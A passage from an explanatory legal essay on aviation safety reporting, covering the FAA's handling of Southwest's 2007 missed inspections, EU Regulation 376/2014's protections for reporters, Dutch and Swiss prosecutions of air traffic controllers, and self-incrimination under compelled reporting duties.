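On March 14, 2007, Southwest discovered that it had missed some of these inspections, and it told the FAA's principal maintenance inspector the next day. *Review of FAA's Safety Oversight of Airlines and Use of Regulatory Partnership Programs* (Scovel, 2008), by the inspector general of the US Department of Transportation, gives the most detailed account of what followed.

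The FAA requires airlines to ground aircraft that don't comply with a directive, and 46 of Southwest's aircraft didn't comply. The inspector didn't tell Southwest to ground them and instead encouraged it to file a voluntary disclosure, which the FAA accepted on March 19. Southwest said in connection with the disclosure that it was now complying, which would have meant every affected aircraft had been inspected or grounded. But it kept flying them for eight days after first notifying the FAA, on 1,451 flights with an estimated 145,000 passengers. Several stopped more than once at airports where Southwest could have inspected them. When Southwest did inspect the aircraft, it found the kind of crack the FAA was worried about in five of them.

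The same inspector was responsible for accepting and closing the disclosure, and nobody had to review either decision. The office manager did not know how serious the violation was. Southwest's manager for regulatory compliance, who ran its disclosure program, had worked for that inspector at the FAA and joined the airline within two weeks of leaving the agency.

Southwest had also made several earlier disclosures about airworthiness directives. The FAA kept accepting its proposed solutions, but between December 2006 and the audit, the airline violated four directives a total of eight times, including five times in 2008. As Scovel points out, the FAA should have checked whether the earlier fixes had worked before accepting another disclosure.

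Two FAA inspectors objected. One had been worried about Southwest's compliance with directives since 2003 and had begun urging a wider review in 2006. After one of the two raised concerns about the case, that inspector was the subject of an anonymous complaint, which was never substantiated, and the FAA removed the inspector from oversight work for five months. An internal FAA review had found by April 2007 that the principal inspector was complicit, but the agency did not begin enforcement against Southwest until November.

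### The fine and the hearings

On March 6, 2008, the FAA proposed fining Southwest Airlines $10.2 million. Its chief executive expressed surprise, saying that the airline had voluntarily reported the problem, agreed on a solution with the FAA and reinspected the aircraft within ten days. He also said the airline had completed more than 99% of the required inspections.

The objection has some merit. Southwest had reported the problem, and an FAA official had encouraged it to use the program and then accepted its disclosure. If the agency can reject its own inspector's acceptance a year later, other airlines may reasonably question how far they can rely on one.

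The FAA answered that the disclosure had never qualified. Its head of safety, Sabatini, testified at a congressional hearing in April 2008 that a disclosure required confirmation that the violation had stopped, and that no inspector could authorise an airline to continue it (Sabatini 2008, *Critical Lapses in FAA Safety Oversight of Airlines*). Sabatini said the fine was for knowingly continuing to fly the aircraft. This seems the better argument, since Southwest knew that it had missed the inspections and that it was still carrying passengers on the affected aircraft. The committee's chairman, James Oberstar, accused FAA managers of "malfeasance bordering on corruption", CBS News reported.

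Southwest eventually settled for $7.5 million, payable in three instalments. The payment would double if the airline failed to make further safety improvements. According to NBC DFW's *Southwest Fined for Flying Without Inspections*, there were 13 of these, concerning personnel, manuals, company organisation and training. The settlement announcement, reproduced by AviationPros, says the original fine covered 59,791 flights without the inspections, far more than the 1,451 that followed the airline's notice. The fine therefore seems to have covered much of the violation Southwest had disclosed, as well as its decision to keep flying.

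### What the FAA changed

The inspector general made eight recommendations. The FAA agreed to have a second official review each disclosure before it was accepted or closed, and to make former inspectors wait before representing an airline in dealings with the agency. It refused to rotate supervisory inspectors between airlines and only partly accepted a proposal for an independent body to investigate its employees' safety concerns. An outside review team also studied the agency for 120 days, and AeroSafety World (2008) lists voluntary disclosure among the subjects of the team's 13 recommendations.

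The FAA reissued its circular in April 2009. Under the current version, a senior manager must agree to both the acceptance and the closure of a disclosure, and the FAA must check for earlier violations with the same root causes. These were the two safeguards most obviously missing in the Southwest case.

These changes make it harder for one inspector to protect an airline, but they don't guarantee that anyone will look at the aircraft. According to the FAA, in the first review the inspector confirms that the airline's submission contains the required elements, including immediate action to stop the violation. Southwest had also said it was complying. A second official who reads the same statement may know no more than the first unless someone compares it with maintenance records or checks which aircraft are still flying.

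Verifying that a violation has stopped matters more for companies than for pilots. The Teterboro pilot's early climb is over by the time the pilot reports it, but a missed inspection remains a danger on every flight until the airline does the work. Grounding aircraft costs money, so if the FAA promises not to fine the airline but doesn't verify that the violation has stopped, the airline can save that money by continuing to fly passengers on uninspected aircraft.

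Despite this case, the FAA still had reason to offer airlines some protection. Sabatini told Congress that, before such programs, airlines often fixed their mistakes without telling the agency. The FAA had not reviewed Southwest's system for complying with directives since 1999, so without the disclosure it might have taken much longer to learn about the missed inspections. But Scovel was concerned that the agency relied too heavily on disclosures, and the neglected review suggests why. An airline can disclose only the violations it has found, so the FAA needs its own inspections to find the rest and to check what the airline tells it.

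## What does EU aviation law forbid regulators and employers to do with a report?

The European Union sets its limits in one binding law, while the FAA makes many of its promises in guidance. The EU law, Regulation (EU) No 376/2014, has applied in every member state since 15 November 2015 and covers pilots, mechanics, air traffic controllers, airport staff and others. The events they report, called "occurrences", range from small hazards to accidents.

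Suppose a mechanic at a European airline changes a wheel late on Friday, forgets the final check of the wheel nut and signs the aircraft back into service. On Sunday, after the aircraft has made six flights, the mechanic remembers and reports the mistake. The aviation regulator, the airline and a public prosecutor each consider punishing the mechanic.

### Who learns the mechanic's name?

The mechanic has 72 hours from noticing the mistake to report it, normally to the airline. The airline then has 72 hours to send the details to its national authority, or to EASA if EASA certified the airline.

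Designated staff at the airline handle the reports and may give the mechanic's name to colleagues only where this is "absolutely necessary" to investigate the event for safety purposes. The authority may never record names in its database. In 2015, European Commission staff, with EASA's help, wrote guidance that encourages airlines not to send names to the authority. EASA's *Easy Access Rules for Occurrence Reporting* (2022) reprints it.

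The European Commission's *Annexes to COM(2020)733* (2020), part of a review of the regulation, found that even when a report left out names, readers could still work out from the circumstances who was involved, especially in small organisations. If only two mechanics worked on the night of an incident, for example, their colleagues would probably guess which of them the report was about.

A country may choose a neutral body to collect the reports, as the FAA chose NASA, but its aviation authority still has full access to the national database for safety work. The European mechanic therefore depends less on secrecy than an American pilot who reports to NASA does, and more on rules about what the regulator may do with a report it has read.

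### For safety only

Under Article 15(2), member states, EASA and aviation organisations may not use information on occurrences, or make it available, "in order to attribute blame or liability". They may use it only to maintain or improve aviation safety.

The Court of Justice of the European Union, the EU's highest court, interpreted this article strictly in *RTL Nederland and RTL Nieuws* (2024). Two Dutch media companies had asked what their government knew about the downing of Flight MH17 over Ukraine in 2014. A minister found three reports in the Dutch database about Ukrainian airspace that year and refused to release them. The Dutch court hearing the case was unsure whether the regulation allowed disclosure, since it requires only "appropriate" confidentiality.

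The Court of Justice answered that the word refers to the measures that protect the secrecy and does not make the secrecy partial. The public has no right to the information in any form, including the authorities' own analyses. The judges also said that the ban on using the information for other purposes follows from this secrecy. The ruling probably helps people like the mechanic, although nobody in the case faced punishment for a report.

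Article 15 sets a general rule. Article 16 deals separately with the different ways in which someone might punish the mechanic.

### The regulator

Article 16(6) requires member states to "refrain from instituting proceedings" over "unpremeditated or inadvertent" infringements they learn of "only because" someone reported them. The forgotten check seems to qualify, so the regulator must not open a case against the mechanic if it first learned about the wheel from the report.

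The rule also covers derivative use. Even if the regulator could prove the omission using only maintenance records it fetched after reading the report, it is barred from opening a case, because it would know about the omission only through the report. The FAA's ban on using NASA reports has a similar effect but excludes accidents, which Article 16(6) covers. The difference may be small in practice, since authorities usually learn about accidents in other ways.

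If an inspector had noticed the loose nut on Saturday, the regulator would have an independent source and could start proceedings. Article 16(7) would still prevent anyone from using information in the report against the mechanic, or against other people it mentions, in disciplinary or administrative proceedings, so the regulator would have to rely on what the inspector saw.

The outcome is less clear if an anonymous tip arrives on Monday, the day after the report. The regulator then knows about the wheel from two sources, and the regulation does not settle whether the regulator still knows "only because" of the report. The regulation also does not specify who must prove how the regulator found out, a question the US Supreme Court settled for compelled testimony in *Kastigar*.

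Article 16(5) also preserves the regulator's power to take any action "necessary for maintaining or improving aviation safety", so it could order an immediate check of the wheel and of other aircraft the mechanic had worked on. It could even suspend the mechanic's licence, but the mechanic could argue that the suspension wasn't "necessary". If a day of retraining would remove the risk, a six-month suspension looks more like a punishment than a safety measure.

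### The employer

Article 16(9) forbids the airline to subject the mechanic to "any prejudice" on the basis of what the mechanic reported. It protects contractors as well as employees, including people whom the report mentions, such as a colleague who was supposed to inspect the wheel afterward. The NASA waiver covers only the person named on the strip.

The colleague still has a reason to report. Under the preamble, people who had a duty to report the same event and intentionally failed to do so should lose their protection and face penalties. Article 16 does not list such a failure among its exceptions, so a court might have to decide how much weight to give the preamble. Either way, a country could penalise the colleague for breaking the duty to report.

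The airline may still act on information from other sources. If its own audit had found the missing check on Saturday, Article 16(9) would not stop it from disciplining the mechanic on that evidence. It can also take measures for safety reasons. The UK CAA's *Occurrence Reporting* (2021), the British aviation regulator's version of the Commission guidance, says these may include extra training. Sending the mechanic on a course is probably lawful, but the airline would struggle to justify a pay cut as a safety measure.

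### When does the mechanic lose these protections?

Under Article 16(10), the protections against proceedings, against use of the report in them and against prejudice by the employer all end in two situations. One is "wilful misconduct", which the regulation does not define. The other is an extreme kind of carelessness, for which the regulation sets a demanding test:

- The person showed a "manifest, severe and serious disregard of an obvious risk".
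- The person also showed a "profound failure of professional responsibility" to take the care that the circumstances evidently required.
- The conduct caused foreseeable damage to a person or property, or seriously compromised aviation safety.

A mechanic who forgets the check hasn't noticed a risk and so isn't disregarding one. The exception should not apply, even if the wheel could have come off. A mechanic who knows the check hasn't been done, but signs anyway because the shift is ending, has probably committed wilful misconduct.

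Many real cases will fall in between. For example, the mechanic might forget the check because everyone in the hangar works from memory instead of following the task card. The mechanic chose to work without the card but did not mean to skip the check. An American pilot who made a comparable choice might lose the NASA waiver under *Ferguson*. The European mechanic has a better argument. If supervisors tolerated the habit, working from memory is hard to call a profound failure by one person, and the airline may be more to blame.

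An earlier EU law, Regulation 216/2008, which was repealed in 2018, had a much shorter exception. Its Article 16, *Protection of the source of information*, also restricted proceedings and prejudice by employers, but withdrew both protections in cases of "gross negligence", without defining the term. The legal test for gross negligence varies by country, so a mechanic who missed a check could have lost protection in one country but not in another. The longer wording in the 2014 regulation sets the same test for all EU countries, and it is probably stricter than the test some national courts would have applied.

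The change may matter less in practice than on paper. The 2014 regulation still uses "gross negligence" in its definition of just culture, and some national bodies also use the term when they explain the exceptions to staff. The Luxembourg government's *Just Culture Body*, for example, tells staff that employers may not sanction people for reporting except for "gross negligence or deliberate breach of the rules". A manager who reads only such a summary might apply the looser test.

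The older law was weaker in other ways. Its protection against employers covered employees who provided information but not colleagues they mentioned, and it expressly preserved national rules on judges' and prosecutors' access to information.

### The prosecutor

Article 16(6) applies "without prejudice to applicable national criminal law". If the country where the mechanic works makes it a crime to endanger an aircraft through carelessness, and its law allows a prosecutor to open a case on the basis of a safety report, Article 16(6) does not prevent the prosecution. Article 16(7) doesn't prevent it either, because it covers only disciplinary and administrative proceedings. The risk is real, since European prosecutors have brought criminal cases against air traffic controllers.

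The prosecutor may still have trouble getting the report. According to the guidance, Article 15 prevents airlines and aviation authorities from disclosing reports to judicial authorities, even where national law allows a criminal case. The prosecutor might know that something went wrong with the wheel, but would have to prove it with witnesses and maintenance records.

The guidance recognises an exception when a formal safety investigation is under way under another EU law, Regulation 996/2010. A court or other competent authority can then order disclosure, but only of strictly necessary data and only if the benefits outweigh the harm to that investigation and to future ones. This gives prosecutors a way to obtain the report after a serious incident but apparently not after a minor one. The guidance is only the Commission's interpretation, though, and a national court might disagree. The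 UK CAA version acknowledges that EU laws can be "vague or unclear" because they result from political compromise.

Article 15(4) requires aviation and judicial authorities to agree in advance on how to balance justice against the supply of safety information. The European Commission (2021) reported that these arrangements still needed work in most member states.

Member states may protect the mechanic more than the regulation requires. They can drop the two exceptions in Article 16(10) or extend the ban on using reports to cover civil and criminal proceedings. The guidance mentions "full impunity" for reporters as a possibility. Member states normally can't add their own rules, even stricter ones, to matters that an EU regulation already covers, but this regulation expressly allows stronger protection. The same forgotten check could therefore lead to a prosecution in one country and to nothing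 worse than retraining in another.

### Internal rules and complaints

Under Article 16(11), the airline must consult staff representatives and then adopt internal rules on how it will apply just culture, especially the ban on prejudice. The guidance recommends an "occurrence review committee", which some companies already use to help apply the protections. Such a committee could consider whether the forgotten check was an honest mistake. The FAA's action program requires a committee that includes the regulator and the union, but the EU regulation does not require any committee, so the airline might judge for itself whether it may punish the mechanic. In its 2020 review, the European Commission could not establish whether every organisation had adopted internal rules.

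If the airline demotes the mechanic, the mechanic can complain to a body that each country must designate under Article 16(12). The airline may not penalise the mechanic for complaining. The Belgian Civil Aviation Authority's *Protection of reporters* directs people to a "Just Culture" body if the government or an employer penalises them.

Countries can choose any organisation for this role, though EASA's guidance encourages them to pick one independent of those who must follow the rules. Romania gave it to its own aviation regulator, the Romanian CAA, in 2019. The CAA's listed tasks include receiving complaints, reviewing companies' internal rules and advising other authorities on penalties. This arrangement may work well for complaints about airlines, but less well for complaints that the regulator itself has wrongly opened a case.

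These bodies may also lack the power to remedy a violation. The regulation lets them review internal rules and advise on remedies and penalties, but it does not empower them to reinstate a mechanic or fine an airline. Each country sets its own penalties, which must be "effective, proportionate and dissuasive". In its 2020 review, about five years after the regulation began to apply, the Commission identified 11 member states that had failed to designate a body responsible for these rules, which left mechanics there with the same rights but no designated body to hear their complaints. The Commission opened infringement cases against those states.

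### Does the airline gain anything?

The airline may have broken the rules too, for example by giving the mechanic too little time to finish the job. Most clauses in Article 16 would not protect it. A "reporter" is a natural person, and Article 16(9) covers employees and contractors. Article 16(7) protects "persons mentioned" in reports, which could in theory include companies, but elsewhere the regulation uses "natural or legal person" to include them.

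The airline's best argument rests on Article 16(6), which bans proceedings over inadvertent infringements without specifying whose they are. The ban covers infringements that come to light through the reports required by Article 4, which airlines as well as individuals must file. An airline that forgot an inspection and reported it could therefore claim that the authority may not fine it. But Article 16's title refers to protecting the source of information, and the European Union justifies the rule in the preamble by saying that "individuals" may fear incriminating themselves. Although the wording allows either reading, one that protects only individuals fits the purpose better.

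The Commission guidance gives the airline little support. Its passage on protecting the information that organisations send to authorities covers who can open the databases and contains no promise about fines. The guidance also says that authorities need this information to oversee the organisations.

EASA makes a broader promise in its policy statement *Occurrence Reporting*: data from the reports it receives "will not be held against the reporting parties". Since EASA collects reports from organisations it certifies, "parties" presumably includes companies. However, the promise is subject to "the applicable rules of law" and binds only EASA, not the national authorities that supervise many airlines.

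EU law does keep an airline's reports secret from the public, and a competitor can normally see only aggregated data or versions without the airline's name. The preamble also rules out using the exchanged information to set "benchmarks for safety performance", which should prevent authorities from ranking airlines by how many mistakes they report. Such a ranking might make an airline with a good reporting system look more dangerous than one that receives no reports.

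The FAA's disclosure program gives American airlines clearer terms than EU law gives European ones. A European airline in Southwest's position could argue that it had missed its inspections inadvertently. But it could not argue this about the eight days when it knew about the problem and chose to keep flying.

### The UK version

The United Kingdom kept the European Union regulation as domestic law after Brexit, with changes that took effect on 31 December 2020. These mainly affect who must follow the rules and who enforces them. The two exceptions and the ban on prejudice by employers stayed the same.

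The EU text of Article 16, *Protection of the information source*, requires "Member States" to refrain from proceedings, while the UK version places this duty on "the CAA", the Civil Aviation Authority. The UK duty is narrower because a member state is responsible for all its public bodies. The effect is probably limited, because the UK text still bans the use of reports against people in disciplinary or administrative proceedings, whichever body brings them. The Secretary of State, a government minister, may also strengthen the protections, as member states can in the EU.

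The CAA now also handles complaints, so a British mechanic who believes that the CAA has wrongly opened a case because of a report must complain to the CAA itself. In the EU, the mechanic could also inform the European Commission, and each country must report to the Commission every five years on how it applies Article 16. The UK removed both checks and did not replace the Commission with another outside body.

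## When can a prosecutor or court still punish someone who reported?

A prosecutor can usually still charge someone who reported a mistake, because most of the limits in aviation bind only regulators and employers. The European regulation leaves national criminal law in place, and the American programs do not cover crimes. Such prosecutions are rare, but Dutch and Swiss prosecutors have charged air traffic controllers over mistakes that injured nobody.

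An aviation authority can promise not to suspend a licence, but it cannot promise that a prosecutor won't bring charges. *Just Culture im Strafrecht* (Müller, 2020) explains that Swiss prosecutors must pursue most offences they learn about, including those committed through carelessness. This duty is meant to ensure equal treatment of suspects and prevent arbitrary decisions. Müller, a former head of the Swiss aviation regulator BAZL, sees a conflict between just culture, under which people are asked to volunteer their mistakes, and criminal law, under which a suspect may stay silent.

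People hurt in an accident also have claims that a regulator cannot waive for them. They may want compensation, and they may want a court to decide in public who was to blame.

### The Schiphol controllers

On 10 December 1998, a Delta Boeing 767 with 138 people aboard began its take-off at Amsterdam's Schiphol airport. Its pilots saw a Boeing 747 being towed across the runway ahead and stopped in time. Flight Safety Foundation (2001) reported no injuries or damage.

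The aviation safety site SKYbrary describes the case in *B763, Delta Air Lines, Amsterdam Schiphol Netherlands, 1998*. The weather hid the runway from the control tower. An assistant controller, who had no ground-radar screen, told a trainee controller where she thought the tow was. The trainee saw it on radar at the edge of the runway, concluded that it had finished crossing, and cleared the Delta flight for take-off. A new panel for the runway stop lights had ambiguous labels, and the trainee's coach was also working as the tower supervisor.

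The Dutch air traffic control service investigated the incident and made 23 recommendations, all about matters such as equipment, staffing and communication. The national safety board later made nine similar ones. Two years after the incident, a prosecutor charged the assistant, the trainee and the coach with providing air traffic control in a way that was or could be dangerous.

In August 2001 a judge acquitted the assistant and sentenced the other two to a fine of about $450 or 20 days in jail. Both sides appealed. In 2002 three judges visited the tower, found all three controllers guilty and imposed no penalty. They treated the case as an "infringement". Dutch law presumes blame for infringements, so the prosecutor did not have to prove it. The judges accepted that the tower's facilities had been "less than optimal" and that the prosecution had deeply affected the controllers' lives.

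SKYbrary's account gives no details of the prosecutor's evidence, but a rule against using the controllers' own reports might not have prevented the case. The Delta pilots had seen the tow, so the authorities did not need a controller's report to learn about it. Both investigations had also published their findings before the first trial.

During the proceedings, the number of incident reports from Dutch controllers fell by 50%. Eric Kroese, who ran the air traffic control service, blamed the prosecution and told Moxon, a reporter for FlightGlobal, "We are still suffering because of it." The figure comes without yearly counts or a comparison with another country, so other changes may have contributed. If the prosecution caused the fall, the controllers were reacting more to the risk of a trial than to the penalty, since the first court imposed a small fine and the second none.

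### Three near misses in Switzerland

Swiss law makes it a crime to disrupt public traffic, including air traffic, in a way that endangers someone's life or health. Doing so through carelessness can bring up to three years in prison. Nobody has to be hurt, but the court must find a "concrete" danger, meaning that injury or death was a near and serious possibility.

Since 2007 Switzerland has promised not to prosecute people who report their own minor mistakes, unless the mistakes were intentional or grossly negligent. The promise does not cover accidents or serious incidents, according to BAZL's *Soll Sicherheitsdenken vor Strafe schützen?* Safety investigators classed the three events below as serious incidents, so the promise did not protect the controllers, who worked for Skyguide, the Swiss air traffic control company.

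The Swiss Federal Criminal Court's *TPF 2019 8* (2019) describes the case that ended in a conviction. On 12 April 2013, the crew of a Ryanair flight asked to climb without giving their call sign. The controller did not check who was asking and cleared a different Ryanair flight. The first crew accepted the clearance, giving their own call sign, and climbed toward an Air Portugal aircraft. The controller did not notice the mix-up until a ground alarm sounded 46 seconds later. Both crews obeyed orders to take evasive action, but the aircraft came within 1.5 kilometres horizontally and 198 metres vertically. The rules required at least 9.3 kilometres or 305 metres.

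The controller argued that the warning systems had worked and that the flight paths would never have crossed. The courts replied that the automatic orders to evade were a sign that a collision was near. The Federal Supreme Court upheld the conviction in June 2019. It reasoned that controllers must anticipate other people's mistakes, according to *Conviction of air traffic controller* (2019), a commentary by the Swiss law firm VISCHER. The controller received a suspended fine of 18,000 francs. The case produced the first final conviction of a Swiss controller, according to AIN's *ATC Reps Warn of Safety Fallout from Swiss Court Ruling* (2019).

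Four months later the same court acquitted another controller, Fabian Hummel. On 15 March 2011 he had cleared two Swiss airliners for take-off within 46 seconds of each other on crossing runways at Zurich Airport. The crew of the second aircraft saw the first one approaching from the right, braked from 250 kilometres per hour and stopped before the crossing. The first crew noticed nothing and flew on.

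A district court acquitted Hummel in 2016, but the Zurich High Court convicted him in 2018. The High Court agreed that the braking itself had endangered nobody, but reasoned that people would have been in danger if the crew had waited for Hummel's order to stop, which came about two seconds later. The Swiss Federal Supreme Court rejected this argument in *6B_332/2019* (2019) because a court must assess the danger from what actually happened. Two aircraft heading toward the same crossing were only an abstract danger, and the crew's quick reaction had kept the danger from becoming concrete.

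The remaining case concerned an incident at the same crossing on 22 August 2012. A controller told a small training aircraft to continue its approach to one runway and, four seconds later, cleared an airliner to take off from the other. The two aircraft passed about 265 metres apart horizontally and 30 metres vertically. A district court convicted the controller, the High Court reversed the conviction, and prosecutors appealed. They argued that only chance and the skill of a flight instructor, who had taken over from a student, had prevented deaths. The Swiss Federal Supreme Court dismissed the appeal in *6B_427/2021* (2022). It noted that the controller had ordered the small aircraft to turn away one second before the alarm, and that an expert had found little danger from the airliner's wake.

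The aircraft in 2012 came much closer together than those in 2013, yet only the 2013 controller was found guilty. The Supreme Court reasoned that in 2013 a concrete danger had already arisen when the crews took evasive action, whereas in the other two cases someone acted before one arose. The distinction is coherent, but controllers would struggle to apply it in advance. Müller thinks the reasoning that cleared Hummel could also have cleared the 2013 controller, because the ground alarm had sounded and both crews had obeyed it at once.

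### Did safety reports supply the evidence?

Official safety investigations helped the prosecution in at least two of the Swiss cases. Hummel and Baumgartner (2023), in *Just Culture in Switzerland*, recall that the prosecutor used the investigators' published report to charge Hummel. The High Court judgment that convicted him, *SB170072* (Obergericht des Kantons Zürich, 2018), lists as the main evidence that report, Hummel's statements to the prosecutor and the courts, several expert opinions, and an internal Skyguide investigation that the prosecutor had obtained. The list does not include an incident report by Hummel, who had accepted the prosecution's account from the start.

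The internal investigation is the most troubling item for an employer that wants its staff to be frank, because what a controller tells the company may shape a document that reaches the prosecutor, even if the controller's own report stays out of court.

In the 2013 case, VISCHER criticises the trial court for assessing the collision risk solely from the safety investigators' analysis, without appointing an expert under the rules of criminal procedure. Those investigators do not decide guilt, and people who help them may incriminate themselves. In the 2012 case, by contrast, a technical expert's calculations were central to the acquittal.

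In a later decision, from December 2020, the Federal Criminal Court held that a criminal court may use what someone told safety investigators in an interview only if that person consents, according to a summary in FFAC's *Urteil des Bundesstrafgerichts vom 18. Dezember 2020 in der Geschäfts-Nr. SK.2020.38* (2021), published by a Swiss aviation law forum. However, the investigators' final report is public and may contain conclusions based partly on those interviews. The consent rule may do little to stop derivative use, in which a prosecutor starts from that report and gathers fresh evidence.

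Switzerland has also stopped requiring investigators to tell people that they may refuse to answer. The government argued that a right to silence conflicts with just culture and that people should in principle have to answer. FFAC's *Gesetzesänderungen 2024 betr. Revision VSZV* (2025) doubts whether the authorities can enforce such a duty, since it rests only on an ordinance. The change makes the consent rule more important, because a controller who feels obliged to talk has no other way to keep the interview out of a trial.

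### Who decides what counts as gross negligence?

Just culture allows punishment for gross negligence, but the Swiss prosecutors did not have to prove negligence that serious. Müller explains that under Swiss case law, any lack of care, however slight, can be enough for a conviction. A controller can therefore commit a crime by making what counts as an honest mistake under aviation law.

Who decides whether someone who reported can be punished depends on how serious the event was. When someone reports their own minor mistake, BAZL decides whether it was grossly negligent. If so, BAZL investigates it as a possible offence or passes the file to prosecutors. After an accident or serious incident, prosecutors decide whether to bring charges, and judges decide whether the person was careless.

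Judges ask what a conscientious person with the same training and abilities would have done in the same situation. This test resembles the European definition of just culture. But the Obergericht des Kantons Zürich adds that people must take more care when harm is more likely or would be worse. A collision between airliners could kill hundreds of people, so judges almost always hold controllers to a very high standard.

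Judges can also disagree about what a controller could have handled. *Neues aus Literatur und Judikatur* (Bärtschi, 2019), a lawyer's presentation on recent cases, compares the two rulings on Hummel's workload. The district court found that he could not have fully mastered the conditions that day. The High Court agreed that they were very demanding but thought a comparable controller could have coped. The Supreme Court did not have to choose between the two rulings because it found no concrete danger.

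Hindsight makes this judgment harder. A judge knows from the start that the two clearances conflicted, and can spend days studying a decision the controller made in seconds. In a 2018 driving case that Müller quotes, the Supreme Court held that a driver who faces a sudden danger is not to blame merely because calm reflection or expert analysis later reveals a better reaction, as long as the driver's actual reaction was understandable. That rule is less useful to a controller whose own mistake created the danger.

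The court's focus on what actually happened keeps judges from convicting people over hypothetical disasters. But it also makes guilt depend on luck, which a just culture tries to avoid. If the other crew had looked up two seconds later, Hummel might have been convicted for the same conduct.

Even people who are acquitted can be kept out of their jobs for years. Hummel lost permission to work in the tower two weeks after the incident and returned for training only in April 2021, ten years later. Meanwhile, the airport and Skyguide made 21 changes, including extra staff at busy times and better alarms for crossing runways.

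### The objection from victims and prosecutors

Many people think someone should answer for a death, even if the mistake behind it was small. A Swiss expert commission proposed that the authorities should not prosecute or punish anyone whose guilt was slight, whatever the consequences. According to Müller, the proposal met strong opposition in a public consultation because it ignored the interests of victims. The government then limited the exemption to cases where both the guilt and the consequences were slight.

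Members of parliament raised a related objection to a later bill that would have protected people who report their own mistakes. Année Politique Suisse, a record of Swiss politics, reports in *Redlichkeitskultur im Schweizer Recht* that the responsible committee supported the aim but thought that giving up prosecution would conflict with the interests of law enforcement. Surgeons, train drivers and builders can also make small mistakes with terrible results, and they may reasonably ask why pilots should receive special treatment.

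BAZL itself has told aviation workers that they are in a privileged position compared with other professions and should accept criminal law when the failing or its consequences are serious. It adds that prosecutors must investigate to some extent before anyone can tell a serious failing from a slight one. This is a good argument against letting the industry decide which cases go ahead, because an airline or air traffic control company that may be partly to blame would be deciding whether outsiders could find out.

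The argument is weaker against a use restriction. If the law keeps a controller's report out of the criminal file, the prosecutor can still bring charges using radar data and witnesses, and a judge still decides who is guilty. Victims lose one piece of evidence, which the controller might never have filed if they had expected it to be used in court.

### What could change

The Schiphol case helped lead to a Dutch plan for a "judge of instruction", who would take advice from an industry panel and decide whether a prosecutor could proceed. The plan would give the court early technical help without letting the industry make the final decision.

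Prosecutors can also learn more about aviation. In 2024 the Dutch prosecution service opened an Aviation Expertise Centre in the province that includes Schiphol. Its staff hope to avoid frequent trials. The Netherlands Public Prosecution Service's *Report on the Aviation Symposium* (2024) quotes the advice "You have to talk to each other." At a training session run by the international controllers' federation, the Dutch aviation prosecutor explained the Dutch system to Swiss prosecutors.

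The European regulation requires aviation and judicial authorities to make advance arrangements, which could specify when a prosecutor may see an internal investigation or ask for an interview. These arrangements cannot release prosecutors from a legal duty to bring charges, so a country that wants to protect those who report from prosecution probably needs a statute.

Under a proposal by the Swiss member of parliament Gregor Rutz, courts would not have punished someone for disrupting traffic if the state had learned of the event only from a safety report. The proposal excluded intentional or grossly negligent conduct, and events that caused injury or serious damage. Müller called it a step in the right direction, but noted that the authorities often hear about an event from several sources at almost the same time. The proposal would probably not have protected Hummel, because journalists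 were asking Skyguide's chief executive for interviews before anyone had filed the incident report.

Rutz withdrew the proposal in 2021 to await a government study, according to *Verbesserung der öffentlichen Sicherheit durch Verankerung der Redlichkeitskultur* (Frick, 2021). The Swiss government then favoured separate rules for each industry and prepared a revision of the Aviation Act (*Luftfahrtgesetz*). A clause in the draft would stop the authorities from using a report to suspend or restrict a licence as a warning to the person who filed it or anyone it names, except in serious cases. This would limit regulators but would not by itself protect anyone from prosecution.

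AeCS's *LFG Amendment Passed by a Clear Majority in the National Council* (2026) reports that the lower house passed the revision by 130 votes to 60 in June 2026. An upper-house committee had finished its work on the bill by August. According to Bluewin's *Airports and airlines should be able to use facial recognition*, the bill would write just culture into law and put federal prosecutors in charge of criminal investigations into accidents and serious incidents. That could bring more expertise to these cases but not necessarily more leniency, since federal prosecutors brought the 2013 case, the only one of the three that ended in a conviction.

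## What changes when the law compels the report?

If the law requires a report, the authority can punish anyone who fails to file it, so it has less need to offer protection in return. The Teterboro pilot's report is voluntary. The pilot breaks no rule by keeping quiet about the early climb, so the FAA has to promise protection to get the pilot's account.

The FAA may be following this logic in its disclosure program for airlines, which excludes companies that must already report failures and defects under other regulations. But many lawmakers protect compulsory reports too. The EU aviation regulation and an American law on cyberattacks both cover voluntary and compulsory reports.

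A duty to report is hard to enforce. An authority can punish a company for not reporting only if it learns about the event some other way. When the company does report, it decides how much to explain. The law can require the date, the place and the damage, but it can't easily make the company admit that a manager put off a repair three times. A company that expects its report to be used as evidence will probably have a lawyer write it. Many duties also depend on judgement, such as whether an incident was serious enough to report, and a company that fears punishment will tend to decide that it wasn't.

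A legal duty to report still reaches companies that would rather hide a problem, whatever protection the authority offers. It also helps honest companies, which may look more dangerous than competitors that report nothing when reporting is voluntary.

The other reason for protecting compulsory reports is fairness.

### The right not to incriminate oneself

Suppose a nurse gives a patient ten times the prescribed dose, and the patient nearly dies. If the law fines nurses who don't report such mistakes and also lets prosecutors use the reports, the nurse must either break the law or help build a criminal case against themselves. A voluntary scheme doesn't create this dilemma, because the nurse can lawfully choose not to report.

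The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids the government to compel people to be witnesses against themselves in a criminal case. Under *Kastigar*, the government may still compel testimony, but it may not use that testimony, or any evidence derived from it, to prosecute the witness.

Even for people, the right against self-incrimination protects only against criminal punishment, so it doesn't generally stop a regulator from suspending a licence or an employer from dismissing someone. American courts also accept some reporting duties that may help convict the person who complies. In *California v. Byers* (1971), the US Supreme Court upheld a law that required drivers involved in accidents to stop and leave their name and address. The duty applied to all drivers, and most accidents involve no crime. Giving a name also admits very little, whereas a detailed account of what went wrong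 is much closer to a confession.

American companies don't have this right. In *Braswell v. United States* (1988), the Supreme Court held that a person who keeps a company's records must hand them over even if the records incriminate that person. The majority feared that prosecutors could otherwise do little about crimes committed through companies, since the evidence is usually in the company's own files. The Court gave the individual only one protection, barring prosecutors from telling the jury who handed over the records.

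EU law gives companies slightly more protection against self-incrimination. In *Orkem v Commission* (1989), a competition case, the Court of Justice held that a company must supply facts and documents even if they help to prove that it broke the rules, but the European Commission may not force it to give answers that amount to admitting the violation. People have a broader right to silence. In *DB v Consob* (2021), an Italian had been fined €50,000 for refusing to answer a financial regulator's questions about insider dealing. The same court held that people may stay silent when their answers could expose them to a criminal penalty, or to an administrative fine severe enough to count as criminal.

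This difference seems justified. A company can't go to prison, and it often holds the only records of what it did. But people write a company's reports, and an engineer who drafts one may have to describe their own mistake. A law can answer most of the fairness objection by protecting the engineer while leaving the company open to a fine. Lawmakers who also want to protect the company need to argue on practical grounds that it would otherwise report less or explain less.

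### How three laws treat a company's report

Suppose a company puts off a security update, and hackers copy its customers' records. The law requires the company to report the attack, but it fears a fine for its poor security.

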